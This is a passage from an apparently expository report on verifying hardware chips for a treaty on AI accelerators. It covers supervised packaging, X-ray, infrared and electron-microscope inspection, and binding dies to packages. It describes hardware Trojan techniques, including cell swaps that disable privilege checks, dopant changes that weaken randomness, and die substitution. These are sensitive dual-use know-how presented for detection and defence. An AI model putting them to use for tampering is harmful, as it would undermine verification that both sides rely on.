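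The chips taken home have not yet generated keys, so neither side can extract secrets from them that matter in service. But they provide no evidence about steps 7 to 9, so the two sides would need a second, smaller draw after tagging. A single altered chip also has only a 4% chance of being one of the 40 that the laboratories open. If the verifier reports finding a Trojan, both sides can open some of the reserve chips together. This should settle the matter if the whole batch was altered, but not if only one chip was.

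Baker and colleagues also point out that a hardware maker neither side trusts could abuse its usual authority to sign software updates. A natural remedy is to require both sides to sign updates as well as certificates. Baker and colleagues think the system also needs a secure way to revoke keys, so that a stolen key does not cause permanent damage. Deciding who can revoke a key is difficult, because if one side can do it alone, it can disable the other's legitimate chips, but if both must agree, a side that has stolen a key can veto its revocation.

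### Spies, trade secrets and fast machines

The inspectors governments send would probably be intelligence officers or report to them. The best protection is to leave them little to steal, by publishing the chip design and keeping keys off the sampled chips. Norway and the United Kingdom found that foreign staff could enter sensitive nuclear sites without compromising national security, though both countries are in NATO and had planned the visits at length. Inspectors could also recruit plant workers after months of shared shifts, or tamper with the machines they are there to check. Sending inspectors around in pairs, one from each side, would make both harder.

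The owner's trade secrets are a bigger obstacle for some packages than others. Ordinary wire bonding is an old process, and a plant could set aside a line for treaty chips, away from its other customers' products. A workshop that Britain and Norway held in 2011 concluded that dedicated facilities for dismantling warheads might help but could cost too much. A wire-bonding line would be much cheaper. Setting aside a line for accelerators would be harder, because advanced packaging is secret and capacity for it is short. Neutral authorities and limited data sharing, as Ilhan and colleagues propose, might help there, but the British exercise showed how little inspectors can conclude when the host decides what they may know.

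Wire-bonding machines attach several wires a second, too fast for an inspector to follow. For 1,000 packages, the plant could slow down. At one package a minute, the batch would take about 17 hours, and the inspectors could stop the line to look at any chip through a microscope. But a treaty might need a chip for every accelerator. At that speed, a million packages would keep one machine busy day and night for almost two years, or 23 machines for a month. The alternative is to record everything and review it afterwards. The markers used at Sarov would help inspectors confirm that a recording was made on the right day in the right room, but not that the die on the machine was genuine, because a careful substitute looks the same in the recording.

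The tester's software is harder to trust, because most large chip testers come from two companies, Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States. A Chinese inspector would have reason to distrust both, and neither side would have written the code. Brotz explains that nobody can verify programmable equipment just by looking at it. The remedy is to start from the agreed requirements and compare the output of each development stage, through source code to the compiled program, with an output the parties already trust. Once they trust a compiled program, they can check that a machine has an exact copy. The earlier comparisons are less certain, and Brotz says the tools for many of them still need research or do not exist.

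A cheaper option for chip testing is for each side to bring its own tester. If one side's test program hid faults, its results would then differ from the other side's. Another useful idea from the design of AVNG is that a tester cannot prepare for a trial it cannot distinguish from a real measurement. Inspectors could mix chips with known faults into the batch without telling the operators, then see whether the testers rejected them. This would catch a tester that passes everything, but not one that passes only chips with a secret mark, unless the other side's tester could also detect the faults in those chips.

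Even with good answers to these objections, the procedure might reassure people more than it protects them. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) warns about measures of this kind, although it also says they can discourage attackers for a while and encourage cooperation between governments. Two sets of inspectors, two tags and two locks would look impressive even if an operator had swapped a die in front of the inspectors. Aarne and Petrie's plan to pay people to attack the process is the best remedy. A team could try to slip a hundred marked substitutes past inspectors at an ordinary packaging plant, and the number that got through would directly measure how well the inspectors do. The trial would not need a treaty, a secret chip or the consent of a rival government.

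## The case for inspecting finished chips

Inspectors who miss a swap on the assembly line may still find the substitute later by examining the finished chip. If both sides can check the chip, neither has to trust the assembly process. Inspectors only have to find the physical difference that tampering leaves in the chip, whether someone bribed an operator, changed the bonding program or exchanged a package in transit.

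Inspection also avoids much of the difficulty of joint supervision. Each side can use its own laboratory, instruments and analysts, and the plant's owner can keep foreign officials out. Both sides can also store spare chips and re-examine them years later, so a cheater has to avoid detection by the microscopes its rival will have in ten years as well as the ones it has now.

Finished chips are hard to inspect because many of their features are so small. An extra die might be a millimetre across, but the finest wires in a silicon interposer are around a micrometre wide (a thousandth of a millimetre), and the smallest parts of a modern transistor measure a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Sharper images also take far more measurements. Imaging a layer of circuitry one millimetre square and 10 micrometres thick means measuring 10 million points if each covers a cube one micrometre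 across, and 10 trillion if each covers a cube 10 nanometres across.

### Finding an extra or wrong die

An X-ray machine can find most extra dies. Metal blocks X-rays much better than silicon or plastic does, so wires and solder stand out. Andrew "bunnie" Huang explains in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) that silicon is nearly transparent to the X-rays that airports use on luggage. An image therefore shows the size of a die and the position of its bond wires, but little of the circuit. Computed tomography (CT) builds a three-dimensional model from X-ray images taken at many angles. The University of Florida's *Lecture 10 IC Reverse Engineering* (2021) includes a CT image, with a resolution of 0.7 micrometres, of a bank card with a FUN chip added, as in the French forgeries.

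An X-ray should show a hidden die's power and signal connections even if its silicon is faint. Inspectors also do not have to open the package to X-ray it, so they can check every chip rather than a sample. But a substitute die of the right size, with its pads in the right places, would look the same as the genuine one.

Huang addresses this problem with infrared light. Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, where camera sensors, also made of silicon, still respond weakly. At 1,000 nanometres, a sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and 0.3 millimetres of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light, so the signal is roughly 100 times weaker than in an ordinary photograph. A brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds compensate for this. Huang removed the infrared filter from a consumer camera,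 lit the back of a chip with infrared LEDs, and photographed the light that the lowest metal layer reflected. Earlier researchers had done something similar with an instrument that cost roughly a million dollars.

Each pixel in Huang's photographs covers between one and two micrometres of chip. This resolution is enough to count the memory blocks and other large units, and to estimate the size of a memory to within a few rows or columns. It is too coarse to show single logic gates, which are about 0.8 micrometres tall in a 28-nanometre process. The photographs would therefore easily reveal a die with a different design, but not a copy of the genuine layout with a few gates changed.

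Infrared inspection works on a chip that is already soldered to its circuit board. Higher-resolution methods usually require sending the chip to a laboratory and back, and the courier could swap it on the way, which Huang calls an "evil courier" attack. With infrared, treaty inspectors could instead take a camera into the prover's data centre and compare each chip with a photograph taken when it was made.

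The camera needs a clear view of the back of the silicon. Many flip-chip packages allow this, and so do the small packages without moulded plastic that are common in phones. A wire-bonded die sits with its back against the base and its face under epoxy, so the camera can see neither side. Designers of a verification chip may have to choose between a package whose wires are easy to count on an X-ray and one that lets inspectors photograph the silicon.

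Huang has since worked with the Baochip-1x, a 22-nanometre chip with partly open source code and a package that allows infrared imaging. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), a post on his blog bunniestudios, looks for hidden memory in the chip. Someone could add a few kilobytes of memory to a chip this size without changing the size of the die, and make that memory respond only after a secret sequence of words. Software would have almost no chance of finding it. But even a small memory needs decoders, amplifiers and drivers around it, and these are large enough to see in an infrared image. An inspector can count the memory blocks and compare the total with the source code.

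Huang estimates that inspection reduces the space for hidden memory from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes at most. Only an attacker who could customise memory inside the foundry might hide even that much, and Huang thinks an infrared scan would probably reveal it at 22 nanometres. A few dozen bytes can still hold a copy of a cryptographic key, which is what a prover would worry about, although the attacker would also need space for the circuits that use it.

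To detect smaller changes, Huang proposes combining infrared images with a self-test. The chip would mix data left over from normal operation into a checksum, so a Trojan would need its own copy of that data to fake the right answer. Each copied bit takes a flip-flop and a few gates. Huang estimates that at 28 nanometres, a few bits would bring the added circuitry to several square micrometres, enough to change how that part of the chip scatters infrared light. This is a back-of-the-envelope figure, not an experimental result.

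### Tracing the wires

Infrared photographs show only the metal nearest the transistors, so an inspector needs X-rays to follow wires through an interposer or the upper layers of a die. Commercial CT scanners typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to one micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, a NIST study by Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026). That is ample for bond wires and solder bumps but only just enough for the finest interposer wiring.

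The NIST team's machine is much sharper. An electron beam strikes a thin platinum film on the back of the chip and produces X-rays from a spot less than 100 nanometres wide. The circuitry is about 10 micrometres from the spot and the detector is 256 millimetres away, so the circuit's shadow on the detector is about 25,000 times larger than the circuit. With a new detector, the team resolved details of 75 to 80 nanometres in a chip from a 130-nanometre process. Scanning about 1,200 cubic micrometres took just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours with the previous detector. The team thinks that less than two hours with the new detector would have given a comparable image.

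Even so, the method is far from ready for whole chips. The NIST sample had 3.3 micrometres of circuitry, and a square millimetre of circuitry that thick would need about 2,800 such scans. These would take more than three years at 10 hours per scan, or almost eight months at two hours per scan. The team also had to grind the chip down from both sides before scanning it, so the chip could not have gone back into service.

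Chips are also hard to scan because they are flat. CT works best when the machine can turn an object all the way round, but X-rays that enter a chip edge-on have to cross millimetres of material. The NIST team could cover only some of the angles, which made its resolution about 1.6 times worse in depth than across the chip. A related method, laminography, turns the sample about a tilted axis so that the beam always passes through the chip's thickness.

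The sharpest X-ray images come from synchrotrons, building-sized particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland use one for ptychography. They move a narrow beam across the sample in steps small enough that neighbouring spots overlap, and record how the X-rays scatter at each spot. An algorithm then works out a structure that fits all the overlapping patterns. The institute's *New X-ray world record* compares this calculation to a virtual lens.

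The institute's results have improved in three steps:

- In 2017 the team imaged chips of both known and unknown design with a resolution of 14.6 nanometres, as *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* reports. One image covered a region of an Intel chip about 10 micrometres across, according to *SLS-2*, a description of plans to upgrade the synchrotron.
- In 2019 it used laminography to image a chip from a 16-nanometre process at 18.9 nanometres. The resolution was slightly worse, but Holler and Guizar-Sicairos, in *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging*, point out that the method suits flat samples that would not survive being milled into pillars. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) showed that such images are good enough to work out correctly which wires connect to which.
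- In 2024 it reached 4 nanometres, which revealed individual transistors. Fattaruso (2024), in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, and that an upgrade due for completion in 2025 could in theory cut this to one.

The small area covered by each scan is still the obstacle. A region 10 micrometres across has an area of less than 80 square micrometres, so imaging a single square millimetre would take more than 12,000 scans, or almost a year and a half even at an hour each. Turning the data into an image also takes a lot of computing, although *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports that machine learning made this step up to 9.57 times faster.

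For now, a synchrotron is best for examining a few important places on a chip, such as its source of randomness or the circuit that controls its life-cycle state. An attacker who knew which places would be examined would make the change somewhere else, so inspectors would do better to keep their choices secret or pick some at random. Inspectors may have several options for access. Holler and Guizar-Sicairos describe their synchrotron in Switzerland as open to scientists and industry worldwide, and rival states would probably accept a Swiss laboratory more easily than any packaging plant. The United States and China also have their own synchrotrons.

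### Checking every transistor

To check the transistors across a whole die, inspectors currently have to destroy it. A scanning electron microscope scans a surface with a fine electron beam and builds an image from the electrons that come back. The Florida lecture gives the microscope's resolution as 10 nanometres, but the microscope images only the surface. Analysts can therefore either strip away the metal layers from the front, photographing each in turn, or remove the silicon from the back to reach the transistor layer directly.

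The best public test of this method is a blind trial described in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023). It used four chips that Moos had designed as a doctoral student and had manufactured in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Since nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, one team changed the design files so that the real chips no longer matched them. Digital chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits from a library for the manufacturing process. The changes made each chip appear to contain four extra cells and six wrong ones, at random positions. In total, 40 of about 3.4 million cells differed.

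The other team did not know what had been changed or where. It milled and etched the chips from the back, photographed them in thousands of overlapping tiles, stitched the tiles together and lined them up with the design files. Its software looked for extra cells by searching for vias, small vertical metal plugs, where the design files showed only filler. It checked for wrong cells by comparing each cell with a picture of another cell with the same label.

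The software found 37 of the 40 changes, including every extra cell. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dust or debris. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* warns that on the smallest chip a single hair could cover a whole row of cells. Steffen Becker, of the same team, told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that people could quickly sort out the false alarms and that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars.

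The pictures from the original trial were sharp enough to reveal the three replaced cells that the trial missed. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, found all the replaced cells by analysing the same pictures with a new method. The method reduces each cell to the positions of its vias, builds a clean model of every cell type from 50 examples, and checks whether each cell matches some other type better than the type on its label.

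| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Extra cells found, Puschner and colleagues | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found, Puschner and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, Puschner and colleagues | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
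| Replaced cells found, Dorschel and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, Dorschel and colleagues | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new method did badly on the 65-nanometre chip because it misidentified bright specks in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using it with the older method, since the two make different mistakes.

The microscope time is manageable for a small chip. At the 28-nanometre rate of about 37 hours per square millimetre, one microscope would take about two weeks to image a security chip of nine square millimetres and more than three years to image an accelerator die of 800 square millimetres. The trial also covered only the transistor layer, so it would have missed a Trojan that changed only the wiring above. Analysts can also remove the wiring layers one at a time. Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025),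 a trade magazine, describes how a beam of argon ions can strip an entire 10-nanometre chip evenly to within nanometres. But the metal lines vary so much in brightness that they are hard to trace with conventional software, and the magazine describes AI methods as much more promising.

### Changes that leave no visible trace

Dorschel and colleagues also found that some cells with different functions have vias in identical places, a problem that better pictures alone may not solve. They laid pairs of cells over each other and scored them by the share of via positions that coincided. Two versions of a simple OR gate, for example, score 0.75 because 12 of the 16 via positions between them match. In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs of cells with different functions scored 1. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the closest pair in the 65-nanometre library scored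 0.97.

Most of these pairs are opposites. For example, an XOR gate outputs one when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs one when they are the same. A designer can build both from almost the same parts with their contacts in the same places, so an attacker can swap one for the other without moving a wire. Dorschel and colleagues used such swaps to disable the privilege checks in Ibex, an open processor design that OpenTitan's chip uses. They needed to change two cells in the 28-nanometre version and three in the 65-nanometre version. After the change, any program on the chip could do whatever the most trusted program could. In a verification chip, that might include reading keys or rewriting a count of computation.

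The researchers did not manufacture the altered chips. They also acknowledge that this simple version of the Trojan would be exposed as soon as a program tried something forbidden and succeeded, and that one with a secret trigger would need many more changed cells. For a treaty chip, the danger is that a state with its own foundry could manufacture a copy with only two altered cells and have the packaging plant swap it in.

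The designer can remedy this by telling the design software not to use the lookalike cells. Dorschel and colleagues tried this on the 28-nanometre design by excluding nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and changed its timing by 0.047%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belonged there. A treaty could make this exclusion a design rule from the beginning.

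Changes to dopants are harder to detect. Dopants are small amounts of other elements that foundries add to particular areas of the silicon to make transistors. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that using the wrong dopant in part of a cell can fix its output at one or zero without changing any visible shape. They also worked out how to use this method to weaken the random number generator in Intel's processors without making it fail its built-in test. According to Huang, ordinary electron microscopy, ptychography and infrared imaging would all miss such a change.

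In 2014 Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal differences in doping under the right conditions. Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging an entire die this way to be costly and difficult, and recommend it as an extra check for chips that justify the expense. The 2025 magazine article reports that an analyst who strips a 10-nanometre chip from the back can see one set of doped regions, the n-wells, early in the process. These wells usually surround many transistors, whereas Becker's method changes much smaller areas, so seeing the wells would not rule out that kind of tampering.

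Huang points out that Becker's targets had no protection against Trojans, and thinks a hardened design might force an attacker to add enough circuitry to be visible in infrared. This is plausible for a Trojan that has to fake a self-test. It is less convincing for a source of randomness, where a few stuck transistors could make the keys guessable without any extra circuitry.

### Something to compare the chip with

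Even with a perfect image of a chip, an inspector needs a reference derived from the design to compare it with. Comparing several chips with one another would expose a single substitute, but as Flashbots notes, it would not reveal a Trojan that they all carried.

Designers write code that describes what the chip does. Software turns this into a list of gates and then into a layout, a file with the exact shapes for each layer. The inspector wants the layout and a way to confirm that it came from the published code. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, calls the whole requirement "proof of fabrication", meaning that anyone should be able to verify that a physical chip matches its open design.

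Layouts are usually secret. Designers need the foundry's process design kit, which includes the library of standard cells, to produce a layout, and foundries normally forbid them to publish anything that would expose the kit. Flashbots counts OpenTitan among the projects that publish much of their design but withhold the layout. The most advanced process Flashbots lists with an open kit is 130 nanometres. Making the same chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 could cost 20 times as much, and the chip could be five to ten times worse in power or speed.

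This might be an acceptable drawback for a verification chip that only signs occasional reports, especially since larger features are easier to inspect. A chip that has to process an accelerator's traffic at full speed would probably need a newer manufacturing process. In that case, the foundry could show the layout to the inspectors without publishing it, but the public could not then check their work. Puschner and colleagues compromised in their trial by releasing their pictures and a simplified version of the design files with the cell libraries anonymised. A foundry might accept similar terms for a treaty.

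Inspection can show that a chip matches the design file used as its reference, but the design review must determine whether that file is safe. Both the Bochum trial and the 2026 study assume that the file contains no Trojan.

### Sharing the chips that inspectors destroy

Only destructive methods can check every transistor, so the chips that inspectors examine most thoroughly can't be used afterward. Opening a chip gives good evidence about the masks but poor evidence about how the packaging plant treated the other chips. Inspectors could get more from each opened chip by taking X-ray and infrared images of it first. Once a laboratory has confirmed that the chip is genuine, those images become the standard for checking the chips that go into service. This comparison would catch a hidden die or a substitute with a different layout, but not a near-perfect copy.

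Several parties could also rely on the same tests. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on Flashbots' forum, sketches how buyers who do not trust the manufacturer, or one another, might do this:

1. The manufacturer registers every chip in a batch on a public ledger. It may include some chips that it has altered on purpose, with a sealed record of which ones they are.
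2. A public source of random numbers selects chips for analysis. A whistleblower can put down money to have a particular chip examined.
3. The analysts publish their results, and the manufacturer then opens the sealed record.
4. Buyers apply for the remaining chips, and another random draw decides who gets which.

Like known-faulty chips at final test, the planted chips would expose an analyst who passes every chip. They could also be used to measure how well honest analysts detect alterations, if the manufacturer included some lookalike cells and dopant changes. However, the manufacturer would then have a legitimate reason to produce altered chips, and some might go missing.

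The workshop participants did not agree on a complete protocol. They could not decide what should happen when an analyst flags a chip as compromised that is not on the planted list. By then the analyst has destroyed the chip, and a false accusation might be as useful to a hostile state as a real discovery. One suggestion was to stop partway through the process and keep the remains as evidence, but a half-dismantled chip can no longer be authenticated with a key. Another was to carry out the analysis in public, like a vote recount.

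Existing techniques might help with both problems. Imaging from the back leaves the transistor layer exposed, so a laboratory that both sides accept could photograph the same surface again. The chip's identity number could also survive. Flashbots warns that blown fuses are large enough for an attacker to read, and inspectors could read the number the same way to match the remains with the batch list. An accuser could still put the right number on a fake chip before opening it, so the two sides would have to keep each sample under joint seal and open it together.

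## The case for binding each die to its package

Supervision protects a chip only until the inspectors leave the plant, and an X-ray shows only what was in the package when it was taken. After that, both sides have to assume that nobody has touched the chip. Package binding would remove the need for that assumption. Each time the chip starts, it would measure some physical feature of its package and use the measurement to produce its signing key. If someone had opened or replaced the package, the key would be wrong. The verifier could check for this every day from another country, with no inspector present.

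Binding a die to its package is most useful for parts that travel a long way. In *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*, Bernstein, Kane and Lantman (2018) describe a component for the Joint Strike Fighter, an American combat aircraft, that changes hands 15 times before installation. They consider chain of custody unworkable in such supply chains. A verification chip might change hands less often, but it would then spend years in the prover's data centre, where the verifier has no custody.

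A signed serial number cannot replace binding the die to its package. If the verifier sends a random number and gets it back with a valid signature, some genuine die must have answered, but the signature doesn't show what else is in the package or whether someone has moved the die to a different one. The stolen chips in the forged French bank cards were genuine and signed correctly throughout, although each sat in another card's plastic behind a second chip.

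### Recording a die before packaging

The simplest improvement is to record a PUF fingerprint of each die at wafer test and check it again after packaging. In one type of PUF, tiny differences between transistors determine whether each cell of the chip's ordinary memory settles at zero or one when the chip powers up. Bellemare favours PUFs for this purpose because not even the manufacturer can predict or control such differences. The chip can also regenerate its key at each start, so it needs no stored copy that someone could find by imaging the fuses.

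A packaging plant can copy an identity number into a substitute die's fuses, but it cannot copy the random differences between transistors. Fingerprinting those differences should therefore catch any die swapped between wafer test and the later check. However, a die keeps its fingerprint when it is moved to another package. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, point out that a silicon PUF typically cannot detect an attack on other parts of the system while the power was off. To detect such an attack, the chip has to measure something outside the silicon.

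### A coating that produces the key

Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues built a chip that measures its own coating (*Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings*, 2006). They sprayed the chip with a hard, opaque material full of random particles of two titanium compounds. Under the coating, the top metal layer held 31 comb-shaped sensors, each 0.12 millimetres square, which measured capacitance (how much electric charge the material above can hold). Each reading depends on which particles lie over the sensor and exactly where they sit, so measuring the coating from outside gives different values.

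The chip turns these readings into a key as follows:

1. One sensor serves as a reference, which cancels out most of the effect of temperature and supply voltage.
2. The chip sorts each of the other 30 readings into one of eight bands. That gives three bits per sensor, or 90 bits in all.
3. At enrolment, the chip combines these bits with a random key to produce correction data, which it stores. The correction data can be public.
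4. At each later start, the chip measures again, uses the correction data to repair small errors and recovers the same key.

The trusted party that enrols the chip also signs the correction data and the chip's public key. The chip checks both signatures and shuts down permanently if either check fails.

In measurements on 36 chips, repeated fingerprints from one chip differed in fewer than 4 of the 90 bits, while fingerprints from two different chips differed in about 45. The team then attacked one chip with a focused ion beam, making two shallow holes in the coating. Ions lodged in the coating and disturbed sensors away from the holes, so the fingerprint changed in 14 bits, too many to correct.

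The prototype's key was too short for real use. Tuyls and colleagues suggest a practical error-correcting code that turns 63 of the 90 bits into a 45-bit key, but a computer trying a billion keys a second could test every such key in about ten hours. They calculate that a 128-bit key would need 174 bits of fingerprint. Even then, an attacker who drilled a hole and captured the damaged measurement would have only about 2<sup>51</sup> candidate keys left, which the same computer could test in 26 days.

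Later theoretical work suggests that many more sensors are needed. In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) find that a practical system needs at least 459 measuring cells of three bits each for 128-bit security. They studied protective foils rather than coatings, but if coatings needed the same number, sensors of the 2006 size would take up 6.6 square millimetres, most of the area of a small security chip. They also prove that earlier schemes cannot reach the required security without leaking information about the key through the correction data.

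The 2006 coating covers only the front of the die, and Tuyls and colleagues leave open whether it would work on the back. Coating the back would also prevent inspectors from photographing the silicon with Huang's camera, because the particles absorb infrared light.

### A swapped die and the check that fails

Suppose a foundry sprays on the coating while the dies are still on the wafer, and both sides attend the wafer test. The numbers below come from the 2006 prototype, and the rest of the example is illustrative.

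Die 412 measures its coating, produces a private key and outputs the matching public key. Both sides sign the public key and list it against number 412. The wafer then goes to an unmonitored packaging plant, where a bribed operator steals die 412 and mounts a substitute. The substitute has the number 412 in its fuses, a coating of the same material, and copies of the public key, the correction data and both signatures.

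When the packages come back, the verifier sends each one a random number to sign. The substitute's coating gives a fingerprint that differs from the recorded one in about 45 bits, and the correction data can repair only 4. If the bits are independent, the chance of a random coating matching to within 4 bits is about one in 460 billion billion. The substitute therefore cannot produce die 412's private key, and its signatures do not match the public key on the list.

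The verifier has to run this check from outside the chip. A genuine chip shuts itself down if its coating is damaged, but an attacker who designed a substitute would leave that step out.

### Covers around a whole circuit board

A coating protects only one die. To protect several parts together, makers of high-security computers for banks and governments wrap the whole board in a fine mesh of wires. A battery-powered circuit monitors the mesh and erases the keys if a wire breaks. Immler and colleagues describe the drawbacks. The circuit must run from the factory onwards, so makers often ship the devices in insulated boxes with gel packs, and the keys are lost if the battery runs flat. One IBM module is rated for use only between 10 and 35 °C.

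Their own cover needs no battery. It is a flexible circuit board that folds over the electronics and contains two layers of crossing electrodes. At power-up, a circuit underneath looks for broken or shorted wires and then measures tiny differences in capacitance at 128 points. These come from random variation in manufacturing, and the circuit derives from them the key that decrypts the device's data. The team made 115 covers in a standard commercial process and attacked several:

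| Attack on the cover | Measuring points that changed | Key material lost |
|---|---|---|
| One 0.3 mm hole | At least 23 of 128 | About 80 bits |
| One 5 mm hole, with the cut electrodes rejoined by thin copper wire | 18 | About 62 bits |
| One 0.3 mm hole, with the cut electrodes rejoined | 8 | About 28 bits |

Immler and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could guess the missing key material in the last case, but doubt that anyone could do much through such a small hole. A second measurement, of total capacitance, would have detected the tampering in every case. The 5-millimetre repair was also easier than a real one, because they rejoined the inner electrodes before fitting the cover. They could not try patching a hole with a piece of another cover, because their laser could not cut the material. They do not claim that the cover gives complete protection. A cover like this might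 suit the enclosure that Petrie and Aarne want around a guarantee processor, because it could protect the connections between parts as well as the parts.

### A radio tag inside the package

DARPA, the US military's research agency, took a different approach to counterfeit parts in its SHIELD programme. DARPA (2015) wanted "an untrained operator at any place along the supply chain" to be able to check any component on the spot, almost for free. The device is a "dielet", a chip 0.1 millimetres square that goes inside another chip's package. Kane, Braun and colleagues, in *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD)*, describe it as a radio tag with its own antennas that draws its power from the reader.

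The dielet receives a secret 256-bit key at wafer test, and a remote server stores a copy. To check a part, someone holds a reader against it. The server sends a challenge through the reader, and the dielet uses its key to answer. Bernstein and colleagues say the check takes one or two seconds, including internet delay, and show a dielet mounted in the package of a programmable chip. Their slides do not report an error rate or any attempt to defeat the system. A DARPA manager quoted by AFCEA puts the cost at under one cent, compared with 25 cents or more for existing security devices.

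SHIELD suits a buyer who trusts the part's maker and worries about criminals further along the supply chain, but it is a poor fit for a treaty. The reader checks only the dielet, so a package with a genuine dielet and a swapped main die would pass. Whoever runs the server holds every key and could make perfect copies of the dielets. The prover would also have to accept a second chip with a radio in every package, which closely resembles the spying device it fears.

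### Chiplets and interposers that check one another

In packages with several dies, the dies can check one another. In AuthenTree, by Tashdid and colleagues, several chiplets from the company that assembles the package check one another and then jointly check the chiplets from other suppliers. They use multi-party computation, a form of cryptography that lets several parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs, so no single chiplet sees all the secrets or decides alone. If a chiplet fails, others retest it over different routes to tell a counterfeit from a bad connection. The whole check takes under a microsecond. But it is reassuring only if the chiplets doing the checking come from different sides, and in an accelerator one company would probably supply all of them.

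The check could also be built into the interposer. *2.5D Root of Trust* describes an interposer that blocks forged messages and gives each chiplet a fixed identity based on its position, so that no chiplet can pose as another. The team simulated a 64-core system. Such an interposer can be made with an older manufacturing process, so a state might be able to produce one domestically. But the design requires trusted assembly as well as a trusted interposer, and assembly is the step in dispute.

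*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) uses the interposer's wiring as a fingerprint. Two signals race along routes of the same nominal length, and a circuit records which arrives first, which depends on small manufacturing differences. The interposer repeats each race, discards the unreliable ones and hashes the remaining results into a short digest. At enrolment, each chiplet hashes its secret identity together with that digest and gives the interposer the result. A chiplet moved to another interposer no longer matches, and neither does a substitute.

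InterPUF can also look for tampering with the wiring. Each route contains switches with a slow and a fast setting. Both routes start with every switch on slow. The controller then moves switches on the losing route to fast until that route wins, and counts how many it moved. If most pairs of routes need two or three switches and one needs nine, something is probably adding delay to that route. The controller compares routes with one another, so it needs no known-good interposer. This is the only method here that might detect a hidden die present from the beginning, since a die that taps a wire usually slows it slightly. But the paper reports no test against a tapped wire, and the delay from a small tap might be indistinguishable from normal variation.

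All the InterPUF results come from simulation and design software. In five simulated chips, 98.2% of the bits stayed the same from one reading to the next. At that rate, a 256-bit fingerprint would have about five wrong bits per reading, and one wrong bit changes the whole digest. A real version would need stricter filtering or error correction, which the design allows for. A machine-learning attack did no better than guessing, which Tashdid and colleagues credit to the scrambling and hashing that hide the raw race results. Those steps would do little to stop someone at the plant who records the races during enrolment. Interposers with switchable routes are still a research topic, and nearly all current interposers have fixed wiring.

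### A genuine die with a hidden neighbour

Enrolment records the package as it is at the time. If the plant has already put a spying die beside the genuine one, the record includes the spying die, and every later check confirms that nothing has changed. Tampering after enrolment may also go undetected, because most of the methods measure only part of the package. Tuyls and colleagues' coating covers only the die, so someone might move the die with its coating intact, or tap the bond wires further out, without changing the fingerprint.

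The table gives a rough judgement of what each method would catch if the tampering came after an honest enrolment.

| Method | Die swapped | Genuine die moved to another package | Hidden die added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon fingerprint | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Coating on the die | Caught | Missed if the coating survives | Missed unless it disturbs the coating |
| Capacitive cover | Probably caught, because the attacker has to get through the cover | Probably caught | Probably caught |
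| SHIELD dielet | Missed | Missed if the dielet moves too | Missed |
| InterPUF | Caught, in principle | Caught, in principle | Possibly caught, if it slows a measured route |

Binding therefore works best together with an inspection. An X-ray at enrolment can find most extra dies, and a cover can then keep that result valid for years. The X-ray need not reveal the key. Immler and colleagues X-rayed their covers in two and three dimensions and could not work out the capacitance values from the images. The two sides would still have to supervise the plant, but only until enrolment, after which the cover would protect the package.

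### Who keeps the records

Binding a die to its package depends on the enrolment records, and most designs rely on an honest party to make them. Tuyls and colleagues assume the enroller is trustworthy. InterPUF enrols chips on the packaging contractor's own test machine, with a security module to sign the logs, and assumes the procedure can be trusted.

Two rival states could enrol chips jointly. If each chip outputs only a public key, the enrolment records contain no secrets and each side can keep a full copy. The chip could contain two signature-checking keys, one from each side, and work only if both sides had signed. Neither side could then enrol a chip alone, but either could still use a rigged tester during a joint enrolment.

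Those checking keys have to be hard to change, so Tuyls and colleagues wire theirs into the silicon. But nobody can update a signature scheme fixed in silicon if a weakness is found later. Designers could start with post-quantum signatures, which are meant to resist attack by quantum computers, but these take up more space on the chip. In a comparison by Tashdid and colleagues, an earlier chiplet scheme on a programmable chip used about 77,000 logic elements with post-quantum signatures and key exchange, but 1,842 with key exchange alone.

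### Heat, age and false alarms

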